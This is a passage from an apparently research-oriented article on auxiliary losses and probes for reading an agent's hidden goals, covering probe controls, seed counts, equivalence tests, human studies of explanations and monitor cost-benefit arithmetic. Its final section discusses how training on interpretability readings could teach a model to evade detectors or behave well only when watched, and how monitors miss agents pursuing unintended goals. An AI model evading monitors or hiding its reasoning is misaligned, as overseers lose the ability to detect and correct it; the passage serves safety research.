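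A classification loss constrains the hidden state much less than this regression loss. Mean squared error pulls every entry of the latent towards a target, whereas a linear classifier with 18 classes depends on at most 17 directions, which leaves at least 111 of the 128 dimensions in the BabyAI agent's LSTM free. A classification loss may therefore not cause the harm that a close match does. It still affects the policy through shared parameters, because the side head's gradient also changes parameters that the policy uses. This is one way the Aware agent in BabyAI could have benefited without using the record of its target.

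### A robot's progress reading

Changing the input can test what a probe's prediction depends on. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) probed π0.5, an agent that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. A linear probe predicted the fraction of an episode's time remaining with an R² of 0.95, accounting for 95 per cent of the variation. The researchers then changed the instruction but not the images, for example from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate". The prediction hardly changed, although the robot's progress towards the new goal should have been zero.

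A probe retrained at a deeper layer with examples of swapped instructions, all labelled as no progress, responded to the instruction, but its R² on ordinary episodes fell to 0.33. The choice of layer was part of the original problem, because even probes trained this way barely responded to the instruction in the first five layers.

However, the original reading may have described the robot's behaviour better. In a separate test with fruit, the researchers changed the object named in the instruction and let the robot act, and it reached for the original fruit in all ten episodes. A probe that showed continuing progress would have matched what the robot was doing, even though the robot was not following the new instruction. The retrained probe would have matched the instruction instead. Labels taken from the instructed task can thus make a probe look more accurate while making it a worse guide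 to behaviour.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried to steer the robot by adding the probe's direction to the hidden state, enough to advance the reading by 0.2. The readings of probes at later layers did not change, and the robot's actions did not come to resemble those from later in the task. They acknowledge testing only one direction, at one layer and one strength. The test was also hard to pass because the images still showed the arm in its present position, where actions from later in the task would make little sense.

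The reading was still useful for monitoring, so a monitor can work without reading anything that drives the agent's actions. An alarm that compared the reading with the expected pace of the task detected episodes with corrupted camera images at an AUC of 0.96. The better of two detectors trained on other kinds of corruption scored 0.89.

### Four combinations

Decodability and use can occur separately or together, which gives four cases:

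| | Used | Little or no sign of use |
|---|---|---|
| **Decodable** | A subject's number, just after the subject | Phrase boundaries in BERT, when the word is visible |
| **Not decodable by the probe tried** | A subject's number, between subject and verb | The answer's letter, at the supervised latents |

The lower-left case depends on the probe. Giulianelli and colleagues found that a classifier trained on all positions read the subject's number poorly in the middle of a sentence, yet the model usually later favoured the correct verb, so it must have kept the information. Classifiers trained separately for each position did much better, because the encoding changes after the subject. Elazar and colleagues write that a model cannot use a property that a probe reads only at chance level, but this holds only if the probe can detect every form of the information that the model can use.

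An auxiliary classification loss is designed to make a fact readable, which moves it from the lower row to the upper one. It need not make the network use the fact, which would move it from right to left. Dingeto's language model, for example, had words that were readable but barely used. A supervisor who wants to predict or correct an agent's behaviour needs facts that are both readable and used, as in the upper-left case.

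### What interventions can miss or create

Altering a hidden state may create one that the network never produces on its own. Suppose two entries of h are always equal, and a researcher sets one to zero. The later layers then receive a combination that never occurred in training, and their output may change even if neither entry matters to the task. Random deletions of the same size help reveal this problem, as they did for grammatical relations in BERT. Substituting a state from another input avoids impossible values, but that state may still be inconsistent with everything else the network has processed.

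Tiwari and colleagues also found that the model still answered "True" or "False" every time after they deleted the shared components, and that the deletion removed only 5.7 per cent of the hidden state's length on average. General damage is therefore a less likely explanation, though even a small change can result in a hidden state that the model would not normally produce.

Deletion can also remove too little or too much. A method that deletes only linearly readable information may leave the same information in a nonlinear form that later layers can use, and deleting one property may also delete correlated properties. If a network keeps a second copy in another layer or can recover the information from the input, deleting the first copy may have no effect even though the network normally uses it.

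Deleting several components together can also hide the network's use of them if their effects cancel out. As Tiwari and colleagues deleted more of the shared components, the number of changed answers rose until about 96 were deleted, then fell because the later deletions pushed the answer in the opposite direction. Most of the changes were from "True" to "False" (86 answers), and only 4 were from "False" to "True". The components influenced the model's answers, but deleting them did not make the answers more truthful.

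## How to measure the trade-off

None of the experiments on side heads measured readability, behaviour and causal use together over enough training runs to measure the trade-off reliably. Van der Meer and colleagues used a single β, which they did not report, and perhaps three seeds per agent. Dingeto varied β but mostly trained one model per setting. The methods for a better experiment already exist, and the BabyAI agents are a convenient example for showing how to combine them.

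### Four arms and a range of β

An arm is a group of agents trained in the same way, with different random seeds. Four arms are enough to separate the effect of the labels from the effect of merely adding a classifier:

| Arm | Gradient from classifier to network | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | None | Reference for task performance |
| Stop-gradient | None | What a classifier can read from an unchanged agent |
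| True labels | From correct labels | The treatment under test |
| Shuffled labels | From labels unrelated to the input | Effect of a second loss without useful content |

The no-classifier and stop-gradient arms should perform equally well, so a difference beyond chance points to a programming error. For example, many reinforcement-learning programs cap the total norm of the gradient at each update. If the classifier's own gradient counts towards the cap, the agent's updates are smaller even with a stop-gradient.

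An experimenter can shuffle the labels by giving each episode the labels from another episode. The shuffled labels are as frequent as the true ones, but the agent's inputs do not predict them. The classifier can do no better than output each object's overall frequency, so its weights on the hidden state shrink, as does the gradient it sends back. If this arm improves as much as the true-label arm, the labels' content did not cause the improvement. This arm can't measure how much storing extra information hurts task performance, because there is no extra information to learn. An optional fifth arm could give each instruction a fixed random label, which the network can learn but doesn't need for the task.

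The two arms whose classifiers affect the network need a range of β values, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3, that runs from no visible effect on decodability to clear damage to the task. Otherwise, a finding of no harm may only mean that β was too low. Reporting the relative sizes of the two losses' gradients at the hidden state also helps, since β alone isn't comparable between networks. Every arm should get the same amount of tuning, because extra tuning may explain a gain.

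### Fair conditions for the probes

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the main criticisms of probes. A score such as 87.8 means little without a comparison, and it may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network represents. The score also depends on the dataset and doesn't show that the network uses the property, and researchers can only probe for properties they think to test. Belinkov concludes that probes are a poor basis for absolute claims about the quality of hidden states, but that with good controls they can support relative claims about how easily a property can be extracted. Well-controlled probes can therefore be used to compare experimental arms, which requires only relative claims.

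The probes must be newly trained, since the training loss of Dingeto's 512-word head fell while newly trained probes found no additional information. Every arm also needs to be probed on the same observations. The experimenter can record episodes from a mixture of agents, run them through each frozen network, and collect the hidden states. Each episode should go entirely into either the fitting set or the test set, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. A second measurement on each agent's own episodes shows what a monitor would encounter in practice.

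Probe scores need a lower and an upper reference point. Belinkov notes that probes can extract a good deal of information even from networks with random weights, so an untrained copy of the agent is a better lower reference than guessing the most common label. For the upper reference, the experimenter can train a separate network to predict the target from the full history of observations.

### Control tasks and selectivity

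A powerful probe can reach high accuracy by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels.

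On hidden states from ELMo, a language model, a linear probe predicted real parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy and randomly assigned ones with 71.2 per cent. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A more powerful probe, with one hidden layer, was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real parts of speech, at 97.3 per cent, but 21.6 points more accurate on the random ones, at 92.8 per cent, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

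Selectivity can also rank two sets of hidden states differently from accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer. The ranking of two arms could reverse in the same way.

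In BabyAI, a control task could give each instruction a random label. It should also account for time, because the first object is usually the target early in an episode and a probe might only detect how many steps have passed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes two controls for sequences. One gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe that beats it must use information other than position. All 50 probes in the paper's main comparison beat the second control.

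*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks reduce to memorisation and don't resemble language, since "love" would always be a noun or always a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe reached 74.48 per cent on the control task and would have ranked as the least selective, although other tests suggested the opposite. The likely reason is that the hidden states contained what the control task needed. An auxiliary loss could cause this problem if it made instructions easier to recognise, because control accuracy would rise and selectivity could fall even as the target became more readable. Papers should therefore report accuracy on both the target and control tasks, along with the difference.

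### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even when one needed far more data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, account for this difference by measuring description length. If Alice and Bob both have the hidden states but only Alice has the labels, the description length is the number of bits she must send for Bob to recover every label, including the bits needed to convey the probe.

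Their "online" version avoids sending the probe itself. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without any prediction, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both then fit the same probe to that block and use its predictions to encode the next one, refit it to everything sent so far, and continue:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | hidden state),

where the sum runs over all later labels and p comes from the latest probe.

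In an example with 1,000 steps and four possible targets, the first 100 labels take 2 bits each to encode, or 200 bits. In one agent, a probe fitted to those labels gives each of the next 400 correct labels a probability of 0.5, so they take 400 bits. After refitting, the probe gives each of the last 500 a probability of 0.9, so they take 76 bits, for a total of 676. In a second agent, the probe reaches 0.9 after the first 100 labels, and the total is 337 bits. The final probes are equally good, but the second agent's target is much easier to read.

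Voita and Titov show that description length can correct a misleading accuracy score. On ELMo's lowest layer, a large nonlinear probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3 per cent) than on real parts of speech (93.7 per cent), so its selectivity would be negative. But the random labels took 302 kilobits to transmit, compared with 173 for the real ones. The description-length results were also stable across ten probe settings. For an agent, each block of data should consist of whole episodes.

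### Unlabelled facts, later training and encoding probes

The auxiliary loss may make other facts harder to decode, so the experimenter should list some unlabelled facts in advance, such as the agent's position, the next target and the number of visits left. Decodability can also fade once the classifier is removed, so part of each arm should train further on reward alone, with fresh probes at several checkpoints. These measurements could follow the example of Wang and colleagues, who measured selectivity at 19 checkpoints spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with three seeds each for the real and control tasks.

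Probe accuracies for different facts are hard to compare. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, identified speakers from a speech model's hidden states with 94.5 per cent accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3 per cent, but these figures don't show which had more influence on the hidden states. Their "encoding probe" instead predicts the hidden state from a set of labelled features, then repeats the prediction without one of them. The rise in unexplained variance measures how much that feature contributed beyond the others.

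Decoding and encoding probes can disagree. In a model tuned to identify speakers, speech sounds were still decodable from the top layers, but removing them from the encoding probe's inputs hardly changed its error. In BabyAI, one could predict the hidden state from the agent's position, direction, instruction and target, then leave out the target and measure how much the error rises. A larger rise in the true-label arm would mean that the label takes up more of the hidden state, which decoding accuracy can't show once it nears 100 per cent. The result depends on which features the researcher includes, and Shen and colleagues stress that it is still a correlation.

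### Behaviour and one test of causal use

Average return should be reported alongside other measures, because an auxiliary loss can change an agent's behaviour without changing its average return. Measuring learning speed requires the whole learning curve, since the loss can help early in training and hurt later. Measuring transfer requires a set of unfamiliar tasks fixed before training. For each task, the report should give the shares of episodes that end in success, in a visit to the wrong object, and in a timeout.

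Two agents can also reach the same endings by different routes. To detect this, the experimenter can run the recorded observations through both and compare their action probabilities at each step:

D = ½ Σ |π₁(a) − π₂(a)|,

where the sum runs over actions. D is 0 when the probabilities match and 1 when the agents never choose the same action. If one agent turns left, turns right or moves forward with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other with 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, then D is 0.2.

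Agents from the same arm also disagree, often harmlessly, since an agent can turn around with either two left turns or two right turns. If D averages 0.12 between seeds of the same arm and 0.20 between the stop-gradient and true-label arms, the auxiliary loss accounts for the difference, about 0.08.

The experimenter should also test whether the agent uses the target information that the probe reads. While the target is still "ball", the experimenter replaces the part of the hidden state that the probe reads with its average value for "box" and keeps it there for the next few steps. If the agent uses this information, it should head for the box too early. As a control, the experimenter replaces an equally large part of the hidden state along random directions. A weak effect in the stop-gradient arm would not prove that the agent ignores the information, because the probe may have found the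 wrong directions.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no cost"

A significance test assumes that two arms perform equally and rejects that assumption only if the data would then be surprising. With few runs, hardly any result is surprising enough to reject it. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) therefore warns that a nonsignificant result shows only a lack of evidence for a difference. With three seeds per arm and a standard deviation of 0.10, a test would miss a true loss of 0.05 in success rate more than 90% of the time, and a loss of 0.20 about half the time.

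Small samples can also produce false differences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained the same algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. A test comparing the groups gave p = 0.0016.

To show that a drop in task performance is small, the experimenter has to reject the hypothesis that it is large. An equivalence test therefore starts from the assumption that the arms differ by at least a margin δ, which the experimenter fixes in advance as the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. The experimenter then runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that performance drops by δ or more and one of the hypothesis that it rises by δ or more. Both hypotheses are rejected at the 5 per cent level exactly when the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and δ.

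Suppose the equivalence margin δ is 0.05, each arm has 69 seeds and the standard deviation is 0.10. If the true-label arm scores 0.01 lower, the 90 per cent interval runs from −0.038 to 0.018, so the arms are equivalent within the margin. If it scores 0.03 lower, the interval runs from −0.058 to −0.002, and equivalence fails. But the 95 per cent interval, from −0.064 to 0.004, includes zero, so the difference isn't significant either. The second result is inconclusive, and researchers who reported only the significance test could mistake it for evidence that performance didn't fall.

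Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, describe a real comparison of two training methods, with two runs each. Their AUCs differed by less than 0.006, but the test failed to show equivalence within a margin of 0.01. With so few runs, it had only about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding. An 80 per cent chance would have required 12 runs per method, even if the methods were equal.

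An engineer who wants readable agents won't object if they also perform better, so a non-inferiority test is enough. It tries to rule out only a loss larger than the margin. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends this test for models with advantages that performance scores don't capture, and gives better interpretability as an example. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sets a strict version, in which the whole 95 per cent interval must exclude a loss that large. Equivalence tests also work for probe scores, where a change in either direction may matter. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses one, with a margin of 0.03, to compare linear and nonlinear probes.

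### How many seeds

For an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power (the chance of detecting a true difference), the number of seeds per arm is

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/Δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation across seeds and Δ is the difference to detect. Van der Meer and colleagues reported a σ of 0.10 for the Aware agent in BEFORE (REPEAT). To detect a change of 0.05 in success,

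n = 2 × 0.01 × 7.85/0.0025 ≈ 63.

Halving the difference quadruples the number of seeds needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) assumes a standard deviation of 0.05 and calculates 16 seeds per arm for a gain of 5 percentage points and 99 for a gain of 2. Knopov and Shvai's formula for equivalence replaces the sum in brackets with 1.645 + 1.28 and Δ with the margin δ. For σ = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, it gives 69 seeds, while the strict non-inferiority test requires 63. Both figures assume that the true difference is zero, and any real loss raises them.

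Extra test episodes are a poor substitute for extra training runs. If an agent succeeds half the time, its measured success rate over 900 episodes has a sampling variance of 0.25/900, or about 0.0003. The variance across seeds is 0.01, so even unlimited testing would remove only 3 per cent of it.

Training 63 agents for every combination of arm and β would take 882 runs with six values of β. Fewer runs are needed if a pilot of about ten seeds per combination, or 140 runs, is used to choose one β. Training 63 agents with new seeds in each of the stop-gradient, true-label and shuffled-label arms then adds 189 runs. The pilot gives only a rough estimate of σ. If ten runs have a standard deviation of 0.10, the 95 per cent interval for σ runs from 0.07 to 0.18, and the required number of seeds ranges from about 30 to 210. Knopov and Shvai found that planning with an upper bound on the pilot's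 variance made undersized experiments much less common.

### Many outcomes and a frontier with intervals

An experiment with this many measurements will produce some false positives. The experimenter should name one main comparison in advance, such as success on the trained level in the true-label arm versus the stop-gradient arm. For the rest, Colas and colleagues describe the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.005 and the number of seeds required rises from 63 to 107. The experimenter can claim without correction that the loss causes no unacceptable harm on any of ten outcomes if all ten non-inferiority tests succeed, but requiring all ten makes the claim harder to establish.

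The main graph should show decodability on one axis and performance on the other, with a faint dot for each trained agent and a mean for each β. To add intervals using the bootstrap, the experimenter draws agents at random with replacement within each β, recomputes the means, and repeats this a few thousand times. Each agent's two scores must stay together, because they may be correlated. The spread of the recomputed means gives an interval on both axes. The share of repetitions in which one β beats another on both scores shows how firmly the second can be ruled out. The bootstrap is unreliable with very few runs. In one of Knopov and Shvai's simulations, 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 84 per cent of the time with two runs per method, but close to 95 per cent of the time with five to eight.

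Joining the best points into a frontier makes the trade-off look too favourable. If six values of β perform equally well and each has ten seeds with a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest of the six averages will exceed the true average by about 0.04 by chance. The new seeds in the main experiment provide an unbiased estimate of performance at the chosen β.

### Reporting checklist

- Every β tried, the relative gradient lengths, and the tuning each arm received
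- Results for all four arms, with the method of shuffling
- Fresh-probe accuracy on shared states and on each agent's own states, with lower and upper reference points
- Real and control accuracy, selectivity, and description length
- Decodability of unlabelled facts, and of all facts after further training without the classifier
- Return, learning curves, transfer, episode endings, and action disagreement within and between arms
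- One intervention on the hidden state, with a random control of the same size
- The number of seeds, the score of every run, and the reason for that number
- The margin and the main comparison, both with proof that they predate the results
- Confidence intervals for every difference, including those that are not significant

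## Deciding how much performance to give up

Measurements can show which combinations of readability and performance are available, but not which one to choose. That depends on what people can do with the information they read from the agent's hidden states and on how much harm the agent does when it pursues the wrong goal.

### Whether the readings help people

No study appears to have tested whether people supervise an agent better when a side head identifies its current target. Studies with people are rare in research on explaining reinforcement-learning agents. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, cite a survey that found them in only 16 of 74 papers. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, add that these studies often measure only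 how confident people feel or how well they think they understand.

The closest test used Minecraft, a block-building game. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) gave people an artificial teammate that followed a small decision tree, a set of nested yes-or-no rules. Participants saw the whole tree, a short phrase stating its current output, or neither.

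In one experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions about it. Both the phrase and the full tree helped them understand the teammate's decisions, but only the full tree significantly improved their predictions of its behaviour. In another, 30 people built a house with the teammate. The 13 slower players finished sooner with the phrase than with no explanation, while the 17 faster players took longer when they had explanations. The researchers divided the players after seeing how long each took to build the house alone, so this difference needs replication. The phrase also came directly from the rule the teammate was following, whereas a side head's output isn't guaranteed to reflect how the agent chooses its actions.

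Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life quickly. They then showed 100 people moments from the game, each with an explanation, and asked which of the four goals the agent had. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Participants were right 53.0 per cent of the time when the explanation was a video of the agent in a similar situation, 34.9 per cent with a forecast of its rewards, 28.7 per cent with a description of its next action, and 22.5 per cent with an image highlighting what influenced that action. The reward forecast helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose a life, because only that agent expected negative rewards.

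Participants were also overconfident. When shown the description of the next action, they felt confident or very confident about 220 of their 400 answers, and only about 28 per cent of those were right. A correct statement of the agent's goal would make this task trivial, but people who misjudge explanations this badly might also believe a wrong statement.

Other studies found benefits for some outcomes and not others:

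- In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the new explanations helped people predict an agent's path better than no explanation did, but not significantly better than other kinds of explanation.
- *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) showed people how a game image would have to change for the agent to act differently. They understood the agents' strategies better, but their trust was no better matched to the agents' abilities.
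- *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two groups of 25 people watching a driving agent. Examples of typical situations helped people anticipate its failures without making them more confident.
- In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), only eight participants noticed a flaw in the agent, and all eight had seen the rewards it expected.

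Explanations built from concepts have helped people play games better. In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) had people play a game before and after a session with an expert agent that explained its moves, for example by saying that a move blocked an opponent's win. In Connect 4, with 75 participants, these explanations improved scores more than naming the move or giving its estimated value. In Lunar Lander, with 105 participants, the explanations helped only after the researchers filtered and grouped them. Participants in Connect 4 earned points for the same concepts that the explanations named, and the researchers did not test whether participants could predict or correct the agent.

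### People correcting labels

The largest study of concept labels involved classification, not agents. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 363 people to spot fraudulent emails and 342 to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items. Those helped by a concept bottleneck model saw eight items that it classified correctly and two that it got wrong.

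| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and six labels | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and six labels that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Showing people the labels along with the model's answer did not significantly improve their overall accuracy in either task. On emails that the model misclassified, however, people who saw fixed labels were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only the answer (p = 0.047).

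About a third of the people who could change labels never did so. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them from the analysis of the bird task, accuracy with changeable labels rose to 86 per cent, significantly above the 79 per cent for people shown only the answer. But this exclusion removes less engaged people from only one group, which they acknowledge may explain part of the difference.

For birds, participants changed 33 per cent of the wrong labels and 5 per cent of the correct ones. For emails, they changed 22 per cent of the wrong labels and 9 per cent of the correct ones. Koh and colleagues simulated corrections that were always right, so their results probably overstate what real corrections would achieve.

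### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose an agent pursues the wrong goal in 5 per cent of episodes, and each of these causes 20 units of harm unless a supervisor stops it. With a probe fitted after training, the supervisor catches 60 per cent of them. An auxiliary loss raises this to 95 per cent but lowers the success rate by 0.02, and each success is worth 1 unit. All these numbers are invented. Per episode,

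benefit = 0.05 × (0.95 − 0.60) × 20 = 0.35,

cost = 0.02 × 1 = 0.02.

The auxiliary loss is worth using, with a net gain of 0.33 units. The net gain would be zero if the harm were 0.02/(0.05 × 0.35), or about 1.1 units.

This assumes that the supervisor acts on every correct alarm. If the supervisor acted on only a third of them, about the rate at which people corrected bird labels, the benefit would fall to 0.12 and the break-even harm would rise to 3.4.

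False alarms can reverse the decision. Suppose the new monitor stops 10 per cent of the episodes in which the agent is pursuing the right goal, compared with 2 per cent for the old one. That adds 0.95 × 0.08 = 0.076 false alarms per episode. If each does 1 unit of harm, the net gain falls to about 0.25. If each does 5 units, because someone has to inspect a warehouse robot in person, the added harm is 0.38 per episode, which exceeds the benefit of the auxiliary loss. In 100 episodes, the new monitor would raise about 4.75 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones, so a supervisor might start to ignore it.

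Labels and maintenance also cost money. In BabyAI, a short program supplies the labels almost for free, but human labels are expensive, and readability may need maintenance, as Dingeto found with language models. Suppose labelling and maintenance cost 10,000 units in total. That is 0.1 units per episode over 100,000 episodes, and the auxiliary loss is still worthwhile. Over 20,000 episodes, it is 0.5 units per episode, which exceeds the benefit.

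A change in behaviour can matter more than a change in the success rate. In BEFORE (REPEAT), the Aware agent's success rate was 10 points higher than the Baseline's, but its rate of outright failure was also 2 points higher. If a success gains 1 unit and an outright failure loses 20, the extra successes gain 0.10 units per episode and the extra failures lose 0.40. Without a monitor to catch the failures, the Baseline would be the better choice whenever a failure loses more than 5 units. The difference in failures is too small to be reliable with so few training runs, but an engineer who looked only at the success rate would miss it.

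An experimenter can use the same reasoning to set the margin for a non-inferiority test. If the harm in the example were only 2 units, the benefit would be 0.035, so the test would need to rule out a drop in success larger than 0.035. With a standard deviation of 0.10 across seeds, the formula for 80 per cent power gives about 130 seeds per arm, even if the true drop is zero.

### When the reading does not follow the agent

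The 95 per cent figure has to come from episodes in which the agent pursued the wrong goal. A supervisor might set an alarm to go off when the side head's prediction differs from the target that the instruction requires. But the side head was trained on labels that always gave the required target, so it may keep predicting that target while the policy pursues something else, in which case the alarm won't go off.

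Suppose that in this case the supervisor catches only 20 per cent of the wrong-goal episodes, fewer than with the old probe, because the reassuring reading makes them watch the agent less closely. Let u be the probability that the reading follows the agent's actual goal. The expected detection rate is then 0.20 + 0.75u, and the net gain is

0.05 × 20 × (0.20 + 0.75u − 0.60) − 0.02 = 0.75u − 0.42.

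The auxiliary loss is worth using only if u exceeds 0.56. Testing whether the side head's output matches the object the agent approaches could change this result, but improving the head's accuracy on ordinary episodes would not.

An alarm can work even if it monitors information the agent does not use, as with the robot's progress reading. Editing the hidden state to correct the agent, however, has no effect unless the policy uses the edited information.

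### Cheaper options

The benefit of an auxiliary loss should be measured against the best alternative, not against having no monitor at all.

| Option | Effect on the agent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted after training | None | The target may be hard to decode |
| Stop-gradient classifier | None | Needs labels during training but can read no more than a well-fitted later probe |
| Auxiliary loss with fewer queries | Can change behaviour | Less readable than with a label at every step |
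| Auxiliary loss with a smaller β | Can change behaviour, probably less | May be too weak to help |

It makes sense to start with a probe fitted afterwards, since the agent computes its hidden states anyway and the probe adds little work. If a linear probe fails, the engineer can try a nonlinear one before changing the agent. Where labels are expensive, the engineer can also try asking less often. The sparse BabyAI agents did as well on the trained levels with about a quarter of the labels, though training took much longer.

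A smaller β can be the best choice even when a larger one passes the break-even test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a smaller weight raises detection to 90 per cent and lowers success by 0.005. Going from there to the full weight catches another 5 per cent of the wrong-goal episodes but lowers success by a further 0.015, which is worthwhile only if the harm exceeds 0.015/(0.05 × 0.05) = 6 units. When the harm is between 1.1 and 6 units, the full weight is better than the probe fitted afterwards, but the smaller weight is better than both.

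### Whether internal readings should enter training at all

Some AI safety researchers generally object to training on internal readings. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes two of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz, in 2025, called training with interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique". He argued that developers should train only on a model's final output, because they need the tools to detect misbehavior and training on the tools' readings would teach the model to defeat them.

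Byrnes agrees with both about the straightforward use of such training in language models, but defends research on a version inspired by the human brain. He argues that the brain's reward system must respond to beliefs, because people can feel distress merely from believing that a distant friend is suffering. He thinks this is safe because the brain, unlike a language model, stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. The reward changes what a person wants, but doesn't directly change the beliefs that the reward system responds to.

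Byrnes qualified his argument in a correction dated 13 February 2026. If the system happens to find a deceptive plan that doesn't set off the detector, the reward will make that plan more likely in future, even though the reward didn't create it. He still considers the approach less obviously doomed than the usual one, but concedes that it may not work.

Other researchers also want more experiments on language models. They point out that all training relies on imperfect measures of good behaviour, and they see no reason in principle to allow measures of a model's output but forbid measures of its internal states. Internal states may also reveal things that output can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it believed someone was watching. If training makes one probe unreliable, a different kind of probe may still work. Critics reply that this puts the burden of proof in the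 wrong place, because developers may adopt a useful technique without an independent detector that could show whether it hides misconduct.

Much of the 2026 debate is about when such training is likely to spoil the detector. One factor is the path of the gradient. If the detector's score is a term in the loss, the gradient passes through the detector and indicates how to change the hidden state to lower the score. If the score is only a reward R, a basic reinforcement-learning update follows

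R ∇ log π(text),

where π(text) is the probability that the model assigns to the text it wrote. This contains no derivative of the detector, so the update has no direct instruction to disguise the hidden state. It can still favour text that the detector misjudges, which is the problem Byrnes describes in his correction.

Refitting the probe repeatedly during training may be riskier than keeping it fixed. If a fixed probe stops working, a new one may still be able to read the model's hidden states, whereas repeated refitting could push the model towards states that no probe of that kind can read. The risk is probably also lower when good behaviour is easy to learn, because there is then less pressure on the model to evade the probe. Probes stayed accurate in Wehner and Fritz's toxicity study, but the study is too small to show how large the risk is.

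Byrnes accepts that there is no sharp line between a probe with a numerical output and an auxiliary output head. The network's design therefore can't determine whether the objection applies. It matters more where the labels come from and what the loss rewards:

| Concern | Known label, trained with cross-entropy | Detector's guess about bad conduct, used as a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Training may reward hiding the fact | No, because hiding it raises the loss | Yes |
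| The classifier used in training is no longer an independent test | Yes | Yes |
| The reading may misdescribe the agent | Yes, if the agent pursues an unintended goal | Yes, if the detector is wrong |

The Aware agent belongs in the middle column, since the environment supplies its labels and the loss rewards correct predictions. The central objection of Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz doesn't apply to it, though the other two concerns do. The objection would apply if an engineer penalised the agent whenever the same classifier predicted a forbidden target. The agent could then reduce the penalty either by choosing another target or by making its target harder to read, so the engineer would need a check not used in training, such as a record of which objects the agent visits.
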